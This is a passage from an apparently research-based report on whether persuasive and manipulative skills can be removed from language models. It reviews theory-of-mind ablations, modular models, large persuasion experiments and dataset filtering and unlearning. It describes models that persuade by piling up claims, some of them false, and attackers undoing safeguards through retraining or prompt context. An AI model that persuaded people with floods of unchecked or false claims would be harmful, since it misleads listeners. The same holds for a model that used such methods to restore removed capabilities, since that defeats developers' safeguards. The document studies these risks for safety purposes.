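Someone who shares Roger's view that developers can remove skills by removing information could cite this experiment, because it shows that changing a tiny, identifiable set of parameters can lower a model's theory-of-mind score by a third. A sceptic could reply that the drop doesn't show that those parameters store an understanding of other minds. To predict where James will look, a model has to keep track of who moved the keys, when, and whether James was in the room. If the parameters mainly help with that tracking, removing them would also make a model worse at reading contracts or summarizing meetings.

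The sceptic's reading fits the copying results and most of the control stories better, but it doesn't fit everything. Jamba was poor at copying long passages, yet it answered the stories about as well as the larger Llama models, and Llama 3 8B's selective loss on the bag stories remains unexplained. On either reading, the altered models still answered roughly 40–50% of the questions correctly, so the ability was damaged but not removed.

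### Theory of mind and implied meaning

People also use theory of mind to understand language. A dinner guest who says "It's getting late" may be asking for a lift home, and the host has to work out what she wants. Linguists call this side of language pragmatics. If a model uses the same mechanisms for pragmatics and for tracking false beliefs, a developer who removes one will damage the other. A model that misses hints would be worse at manipulation, but also at noticing when a user who writes "I'm fine" is upset.

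In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms shared by theory of mind and pragmatics, starting with test scores. They gave 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions to 48 openly available models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (correlation of 0.68). This alone is weak evidence of shared mechanisms, because larger models are better at most things. But after the researchers controlled for model size and type of training, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language did.

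They then looked inside 20 of the models, using a method borrowed from brain imaging. They wrote pairs of similar stories, only one of which required theory of mind. In one pair, the first story is about a man who does not know that someone has moved his keys, and the second is about a printed bus timetable that has gone out of date. Both stories involve incorrect information, but only the man has a belief. In another pair, Nora offers Ben half of €20 and a computer glitch changes the offer to €1. The model has to say either what Ben thinks Nora is doing or how much money he ends up with.

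For each pair, the researchers recorded the activity of every unit in the model just before it answered. They selected up to 1% of the units, those whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, and set them to zero. As a comparison, they switched off the same number of units that had responded least to the difference. They estimated the effects with a statistical model, in which higher numbers mean more harm:

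| Effect of switching off the theory-of-mind units | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Fall in pragmatics scores | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Fall in general language scores | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Extra harm to theory of mind, relative to the comparison units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Extra harm to pragmatics, relative to the comparison units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

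The first three rows fit the idea of a social faculty that includes pragmatics and is separate from general language. The last two rows weaken it, because switching off the theory-of-mind units did only slightly more harm than switching off the comparison units. Much of the fall may therefore have come from switching off so many units at once, whatever their function. The researchers also expected more harm to pragmatics than to general language, but could not confirm it (0.17, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.41). They call their evidence for shared machinery "suggestive", which seems right.

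Stories about false beliefs and economic games produced most of the extra harm. A set about irony and deceit should have been closest to pragmatics, but it did no more harm than its comparison units, a result Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

Switching off the units that mattered most harmed entity tracking, which means following which object is where after several moves, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. Wu and colleagues' results, obtained with a different method, pointed in a similar direction. False-belief tests probably measure both keeping track of a situation and reasoning about minds. A developer who used them to choose which parameters to delete would risk removing the ability to keep track of situations, which almost every use of a model needs.

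### Neurons for social reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports more support for separation. The human brain has largely distinct networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. The researchers used 46 tasks across these four domains to test whether six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters had developed a similar division.

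Each task consists of paired questions that differ in one detail, such as whether Ali has just won or lost a competition, followed by a question about how he feels. To estimate how much each neuron matters, the researchers multiplied two quantities:

importance ≈ (activity in one version − activity in the other) × (effect of that activity on the answer)

The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then disrupted one task's neurons by replacing their activity with that from the other version of the question, and measured accuracy on every other task.

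| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting social neurons harmed social tasks about four times as much as other tasks, so social reasoning is partly separate in these models. Vocabulary doesn't fully explain this separation, because GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

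However, the fall within the social domain was the smallest of the four. This may be because social reasoning consists of several abilities. Only two of the nine social tasks asked about beliefs and goals, and the rest covered emotions, relationships and social norms. The neurons that matter for judging whether a remark is rude may contribute little to working out what someone believes. Disrupting the neurons for all nine tasks together would presumably do more damage, but it would also take away the model's understanding of rudeness and grief.

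These results are compatible with the evidence that theory of mind depends on general tracking, because the method can miss such tracking. It gives zero importance to any neuron whose activity is the same in both versions of a question. If a model tracks Ali in the same way whether he wins or loses, the neurons that do so will not appear in the results, even if the model could not answer without them. So models may have some neurons specific to social reasoning and still rely on general machinery to use them.

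### Models with a social module

A developer can try to put theory of mind in a known place from the start, instead of searching for it in a finished model. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* with two small open models of about one billion parameters each. They made four copies of every layer, intended for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world respectively. A small program called a router sends each token to one of the four copies.

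The researchers first trained the copies on 3,055 worked examples in which GPT-4o had labelled every sentence with one of the four domains. They then trained the router on the same examples, and finally the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The early specialisation largely remained after this last stage. The router sent most tokens from texts about empathy to the social module, and most tokens from mathematics problems to the logic module.

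A developer can switch off a module without retraining. Removing the logic module greatly reduced accuracy in mathematics, while removing the social module slightly improved it. When the researchers removed the module they considered least relevant to GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the Llama version's score rose from 34.7% to 39.0% and the OLMo version's from 45.5% to 47.6%. Removing the language module usually reduced performance on every test to chance. The conference version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for mathematics in models with one and three billion parameters.

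The modules also did little harm to general performance. Across the tests, the modular Llama model averaged 36.3%, compared with 35.8% for an ordinary model with the same training. A company could therefore use this design for an invoice-sorting program and remove the social module before release. Someone who downloaded the program could not simply switch the module back on, because its parameters would be missing.

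But the modules may be less specialized than their labels imply. In one set of tests, removing the world-knowledge module also substantially lowered scores on social questions, so some social ability lay outside the social module. A search for units that responded to theory of mind did not find them concentrated in the social module, perhaps because the search used only ten pairs of stories. The last stage of training also updates every module on general text, so each could learn about people. The benchmarks did not measure persuasion, so it is unknown how removing the social module affects manipulation.

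### Persuasion without planning

The case for removing theory of mind assumes that persuasion depends on it. In Moore and colleagues' policy game, o3 rarely persuaded a rational program when it had to ask what the program knew and wanted, but it persuaded people much more often. To find out why, the researchers calculated what the program would have chosen if it had heard the same facts as the people.

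When people played an assigned role and the persuader had to ask to learn their preferences, the facts the persuader gave them would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. Little of o3's or the humans' success with people came from choosing exactly the right facts. In these games, o3 asked about the other player's knowledge or preferences an average of 0.4 times per game, so it usually didn't ask at all.

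People made up for this by volunteering information. A player might ask which option was best for the environment, and so reveal what he had been told to value. People were also more accommodating. When two options looked equally good, the program kept its original choice, while a person might accept the one the persuader wanted. In 19% of games the person's choice was better for him than the program's would have been, and it was almost never worse, so o3 had not persuaded people by tricking them into bad decisions.

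The pattern held when people acted on their own preferences. When those preferences were hidden, o3 succeeded in 43% of games and human persuaders in 37%, not a significant difference. When they were visible, o3 succeeded in 94% and humans in 54%, although o3 played only 18 such games. The researchers suggest that o3 succeeded partly by giving people a lot of information and partly by changing how much they cared about each consideration.

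A model that persuades people without planning around their beliefs may still have some theory of mind. Moore and colleagues distinguish an associative kind, which links cues to likely beliefs and behaviour, from a causal kind, which represents how beliefs and desires produce behaviour and so supports planning. They think o3 has the associative kind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) introduced the first version of their game, in which humans also beat o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, when players had to discover the program's information and preferences.

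Removing only the ability to plan would probably leave a model like o3 about as persuasive as before in short conversations. Removing the associative kind of understanding as well might make it less persuasive, since a model that could not connect "I've already been scammed once" with distrust would respond badly. But tutors and customer service assistants depend on the same associations. A long fraud may rely more on planning, because the fraudster has to decide what to reveal early so that the victim will believe him months later. The policy game did not test this, because it took a single short conversation.

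Researchers could also look for signs of persuasion in a model's activity with a linear probe. This is a simple classifier, trained on conversations that people have already labelled, which takes the model's activity *h* at some layer and estimates the probability that, for example, the listener is changing his mind:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training the probe sets its weights *w* and constant *b*. A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains the information in an easily read form, but not that the model uses it. A model that reads a conversation will represent much of what happens in it, including whether someone has been persuaded, just as it represents the topic. Even a direction derived from persuasive text may not control persuasion. Chang and colleagues added one to Qwen and found no consistent effect.

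A more direct experiment would be to switch off the theory-of-mind units in one copy of a model and then have it talk to people in the policy game. For comparison, researchers would switch off different units in a second copy, chosen so that both copies lost the same amount of general language ability. If the first copy persuaded fewer people than the second, theory of mind would be a plausible target for removal. The researchers would then need to check whether the first copy could still teach algebra to a confused pupil.

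## What makes language models persuasive

In Moore and colleagues' policy game, o3 often persuaded people without finding out what they knew or wanted, so much of its success must have come from something else. It may have used tactics such as storytelling or flattery, had plenty of facts to offer, or just been good at most language tasks. Outside the game, a company or campaign can also give a model information about listeners, such as their age, politics and past purchases.

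A developer could try to filter out descriptions of tactics and refuse to supply personal data. But facts about subjects like housing or vaccines are a large part of what people want from a model, and nobody would pay for a model without general ability. What removal could achieve therefore depends on which of these ingredients makes models persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran what they believe is the largest experiment on this question. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The model argued for one of 707 positions, on subjects such as mortgage rates and public sector strikes. Conversations lasted nine minutes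 on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion by comparing the two groups:

effect = (mean agreement after a persuasive conversation) − (mean agreement in the control group)

The average effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions and its information about the listener to estimate how much each contributed.

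### Tactics against plain information

In each conversation the model received one of eight instructions:

| Instruction | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and a lot of evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own values |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing |
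| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical devices from debates in Parliament |
| Free choice | Use any or none of the above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

Telling the model to use information worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from a basic instruction to be persuasive. The next best instruction improved on the basic one by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these tactics may still work when people use them, since listeners may find a machine less empathic. Storytelling is also an odd task for a model, which has no personal experiences to share.

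These results show that telling a model to use a tactic adds little. The basic instruction left the model free to use whatever it knew, so the results don't show how well it would persuade if it had never learned any tactics.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers trained two open-weight Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. A developer who wanted to remove persuasion might put much the same material in a forget set. Training on the conversations raised the models' persuasive effect by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The models may already have learned the same things from ordinary text. If so, removing the conversations from a training collection would also change little, because the ordinary text would still be there.

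Most of the tactics in the table are respectable, so the experiment provides little evidence about guilt, fear and false deadlines. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with Gemini provide better evidence about those. In those experiments, more manipulation produced more influence on some measures in finance and health, but not in public policy.

Akbulut and colleagues also found significant differences between Britain, the United States and India, which makes it harder to identify a technique that works everywhere. They call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a participant who changed her mind may have been persuaded by honest arguments in the same conversation rather than by manipulation.

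### Knowing the listener

Many people worry that AI systems will tailor arguments to each voter, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive. On average, it added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none of the three methods they tested added more than one point. The first method gave models the participant's initial rating and her written explanation of it. The second trained models on conversations that included such details along with nine others, such as age, education and party. The third used the same details to help choose the most persuasive of several draft replies.

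Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose half an audience are pensioners and half are students. If an argument about cost moves both groups by 8 points and an argument about safety moves both by 6, the speaker should talk about cost to everyone, and gains nothing from knowing which group a listener belongs to. But if cost moves pensioners by 10 points and students by 4, while safety moves pensioners by 4 and students by 10, then using either argument on everyone averages 7 points, and giving each group the argument that moves it more averages 10. The small effect of personalisation suggests that political arguments are more like the first case.

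Researchers disagree about how much tailoring a message to its audience makes it more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) write that most scholars accept that tailored messages are more persuasive, but that others dispute whether groups respond so differently. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better than general ones. However, in two American studies reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

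*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. In Poland, one version of the chatbot did not personalise its arguments. This made no significant difference to which candidate people said they would vote for, but the chatbot was less successful at making supporters of the candidate Rafał Trzaskowski more likely to vote.

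These experiments mainly test whether a model is more persuasive when it has information about the listener beforehand. Without that information, a model can still read what she types and answer her objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. The extra effect may come from answering objections, but a conversation also leaves room for more facts.

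Personal information is probably more useful in fraud than in politics. Knowing that a woman is 74 and votes Conservative gives only a hint about which political argument will move her, whereas a thief who knows that her grandson Tom is travelling in Spain has most of his story. No change to the model's training data would remove this information, because the thief would get it from social media and put it in the prompt.

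### How many claims a model makes

To find out why the information instruction worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Rents rose by 9% last year" counts as a fact-checkable claim, while "everyone deserves a decent home" does not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87).

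Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation was 0.77, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few instructions (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). In an analysis that also included differences in models and training, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and for 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves.

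An instruction to supply facts may also make a model sound more confident or write at greater length, so these figures do not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. A more direct test is to tell a model not to use facts, as Lin and colleagues did during the 2025 Canadian federal election. Normally, a chatbot that argued for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.20 percentage points. When it had to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was 2.46 points.

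Avoiding facts made no significant difference to vote choice when the chatbot argued for Poilievre's opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. The Canadian result is therefore good evidence that facts can matter a great deal, but weak evidence that they always do. Science Media Centre Spain's summary of this research, *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, reports that both teams attribute chatbots' power less to psychological manipulation than to accumulated factual claims. That explanation fits the British experiment well, but is too strong for vote choice in Poland.

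### When the claims are false

A fact-checkable claim can be false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and rated 81% of them as accurate. But the instruction that made the newest models most persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
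| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying, so a developer who targeted the lying might not make them less persuasive. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction changed the model's accuracy so little. Across all conditions, among models that made the same number of claims, those that made more false ones were not more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, much as a student who has to fill ten pages will write down things he isn't sure of.

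The researchers also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training, instruction and personalisation. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average system made 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate.

Accuracy can also differ by political side. Commenting on Lin and colleagues' work, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that political persuasion by AI can spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are told to stay truthful (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

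These results are a problem for removal. If a false claim about rents persuades a listener about as well as a true one, a model whose knowledge of housing was deleted could still argue about housing by making up more of its claims.

### Size and training

Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the amount of computation that went into pre-training, and found that ten times as much computation went with a gain of 1.59 points. Taking 10.6 points as the effect of the largest models available in early 2025, and *C* as a model's computation relative to theirs, their estimate is roughly

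effect ≈ 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(C)

A model with a hundred times as much computation would therefore reach about 13.8 points. Among models with identical post-training, the gain for each tenfold increase in computation was slightly larger, at 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. Some of the gain may have little to do with persuasion. A very small model can drift off the subject or start arguing for the wrong side, and a larger one will do better just by avoiding these mistakes.

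Post-training mattered more than scale. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. They don't know what OpenAI changed. The newer version was also less accurate.

The researchers' own most successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores the persuader's draft replies. They trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far people changed their minds. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 drafts, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This raised the effect of the open-weight Llama models by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. The smallest, with eight billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older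 GPT-4o. The largest gain the researchers report from post-training is 51%. Models that companies had already post-trained gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

This method does not change the persuader's parameters, so the small Llama model could already write every reply that the reward model picked. To prevent the improvement, a developer would have to make sure that none of a dozen drafts was persuasive, which is much harder than making the average draft less persuasive. The method also needed a record of which conversations had changed people's minds, and such records are scarce. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, does not let its researchers share transcripts with outsiders, partly because transcripts labeled with their results could be used to train persuasive models.

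### Debaters, canvassers and a speed limit

If information density explains why some models persuade better than others, it might also explain how models compare with people, who write much more slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. In the first three experiments, they discussed British policies, and the AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to supply information. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

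| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
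| AI systems | An instruction to supply information | About 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching did not significantly improve their results, and no individual in any group clearly beat the AI's average.

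The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to write at human speed and length. Models only loosely follow instructions about length, so the researchers adjusted the word limit every day. If *E* is the length they were aiming for, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of the conversations already completed, then the next day's limit was

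limit = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

For example, if the aim was 51 words and the model had averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, the new limit would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words.

The slower AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). At full speed, the AI had led by 4.1 points. Slowing it down cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their feeling of being understood fell by only about 7 points, and they found the slower AI more human.

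Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, being an AI made no statistically significant difference.

This explanation fits the coached debaters less well. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies they went from roughly three claims to between four and five. The slower AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. So either the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, or something besides the number of claims also matters.

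Speed explains the AI's lead but not the rest of its persuasiveness, since at human speed it still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, as much as some of the best debaters in the world. A company could reduce its chatbot's influence by about 4 points without removing any knowledge, by slowing it down or shortening its replies, but someone running an open-weight model would have no reason to do so.

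### Why more claims persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may persuade the listener a little more. With more claims, she may be more likely to hear the one that matters to her. Or she may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

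If persuasion depends on the chance of hitting on the right argument, making many arguments can replace knowing the listener. A model that makes 37 claims doesn't have to guess which one a young mother will care about, as a canvasser with time for only four does. This would help explain why personalisation adds so little, and why o3 persuaded people in the policy game even though it chose its facts poorly.

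If listeners count arguments instead of weighing them, making many claims is closer to manipulation than it looks. A listener who receives 37 claims in about 14 minutes, while also reading and typing, has little time to examine them. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

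But a developer could not find this kind of influence by looking for manipulative text. Each sentence might be an ordinary statement about hospital waiting times, like thousands in an encyclopedia. The number of statements overwhelms the listener, and the model produces that number when it replies.

### Asking for money

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuasion could change what participants did with money, not just their ratings on a screen. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The experiment compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

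Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI got more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more.

It is less clear that information explains this result. The researchers did not include a slower AI in this experiment, so they cannot say whether the lead would have disappeared. In their earlier work, information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, and effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques they were asked about. The largest differences were in helping them plan how to act and in building up from small commitments to larger ones, a tactic that salespeople have named and taught. However, the AI may have led on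 every technique simply because people who felt convinced rated everything highly.

Tactics could therefore explain more of the donation result than of the results on opinions. To find out how much, researchers could repeat the experiment with one AI limited to facts about the charity and another limited to the sales techniques.

### From political argument to fraud

These experiments found little that a developer could delete to make a model less persuasive in political argument. Instructing the model to supply facts worked better than any named tactic, personal data added less than a point, and training on thousands of successful conversations had no measurable benefit. To make a model much worse at arguing about immigration, a developer would have to remove most of what it knows about immigration. Even then, the model could make up claims or find them with a search tool.

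The same conclusion may not apply to fraud, because Akbulut and colleagues deliberately kept the possible harm in their experiments small, and none of these experiments tested threats. A man who believes that the police will arrest him at five o'clock is reacting to a threat rather than weighing evidence about public policy.

Making many claims may even be a bad strategy for a fraudster. In a discussion of rail fares, a false figure does the speaker no harm if the listener doesn't check it. But a caller who pretends to be from a bank risks being caught with every detail he gives, because the victim may know her own balance or her branch manager's name. He probably does better with a few well-chosen claims and a reason for her not to ring back. If so, choosing the right claims matters more in fraud than in politics, and knowing how a bank checks its customers might matter more too.

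The experiments also involved brief conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already trusts. A romance fraudster spends months building that trust, and a 14-minute conversation about policy cannot test its effect.

The effects fade, but that doesn't help much. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Fading matters to a political party that wants votes next spring, but a thief only needs the victim to believe him until the transfer goes through.

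## Whether removal works for skills and whether it lasts

Fraud may depend more on particular knowledge, such as how a bank checks its customers, than political argument does. To remove that knowledge, a developer needs a method that works and that a fraudster cannot easily reverse. The best evidence on both points comes from biology and medicine, where researchers have kept whole subjects out of models and then tried to restore them.

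### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They used published science as a stand-in for truly dangerous secrets. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on subjects such as virology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training collection. About 92% of documents passed this cheap check.
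2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The second stage keeps harmless documents from being removed, such as a news story that mentions two pathogens. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this stage and removed every document with two listed terms, which amounted to 8–9% of the collection. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

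The standard multiple-choice test of this material is an unreliable measure of knowledge, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology and on common-sense reasoning showed no overall decline, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

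The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing science by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, added after pre-training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as many. Circuit breaking, one of the best rival methods, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on unwanted subjects. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the unwanted science.

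O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a large number, since someone who can run a hundred can usually run several thousand more for little extra money. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The dataset and tests they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. This obstacle is much smaller for persuasion, because anyone can collect advertisements, sermons and political speeches for free, though records of which conversations changed people's minds are harder to get.

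Filtering also did not stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues offer the reassurance that a person who can find the dangerous paper could read it without a model's help. This is less reassuring for fraud, because a thief with ten pages of sales tactics still has to write to thousands of people and answer their replies, and the model would do that work for him.

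They also tested something close to Roger's idea of teaching a model false facts. They had a language model rewrite the unwanted papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed these versions into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

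Success with one filter doesn't guarantee success with another. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues write that such results are hard to compare because companies often don't publish how much text they removed.

### Filtering word by word

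Rathi and Radford tested two ways of filtering individual tokens. In the first, the model still reads the medical words in a document but does not learn to predict them. In the second, a blank marker replaces each medical word, so the model never sees it.

To measure the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to become equally bad at predicting medical text. If a filtered model trained with computation *C* is only as good as an unfiltered one trained with the smaller amount *C′*, then

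slowdown = C / C′

For the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing words with blanks gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that the model learned only as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. The slowdown grew steadily from the smallest models, with 61 million parameters, to the largest. This is encouraging for developers of large models, although even the largest model tested is tiny by current standards.

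Token filtering also lasted longer under retraining. Restoring the medical knowledge of a 1.8-billion-parameter model took 13 times as much text after blanking as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering over other safeguards, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the filter, the subject and the comparison.

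The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. On one of them, the models had to read descriptions of patients and decide what was wrong with them or what to do. When the models had to answer in their own words, one of them wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Diagnosis requires skill as well as factual knowledge, so these results support Roger's argument that a developer can remove a skill by removing the information it depends on.

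But the researchers removed the skill by removing its entire subject, medicine, which is easy to recognize by its vocabulary. Doing the same for manipulation would mean removing everything about how people think and feel. A model trained that way would be closer to Hubinger's STEM AI than to an assistant.

Medicine's distinctive vocabulary also makes labelling easier. Even so, Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they introduced a few more errors by flipping labels at random, filtering became much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well. Labels for manipulation would probably contain far more errors, since annotators would often have to guess the writer's motive.

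They also found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole documents or sentences worked almost as well as one trained on labels for single words, which might help with this. An annotator could label an entire letter as fraudulent and use the classifier to find the incriminating words. This may work less well for fraud than for medicine, because medical text contains distinctively medical words, while the words that matter in a fraudulent charity appeal might be ordinary ones such as "Friday" and "£20".

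### Testing whether facts are gone

Filtering requires a new training run, which a developer may not be able to afford. Unlearning is cheaper, but it is harder to tell whether it has worked. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed the relearning test to check this. They list manipulating people among the dangerous skills models have, but ran the test only on factual questions.

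They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its parameters should look no different from how they would have looked had the answer been 1949. Let *Y* be the correct answer, treated as something that could have varied, θ the original parameters and *U*(θ) the parameters after unlearning. Removal then means

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

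where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment:

1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of 785 unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them.
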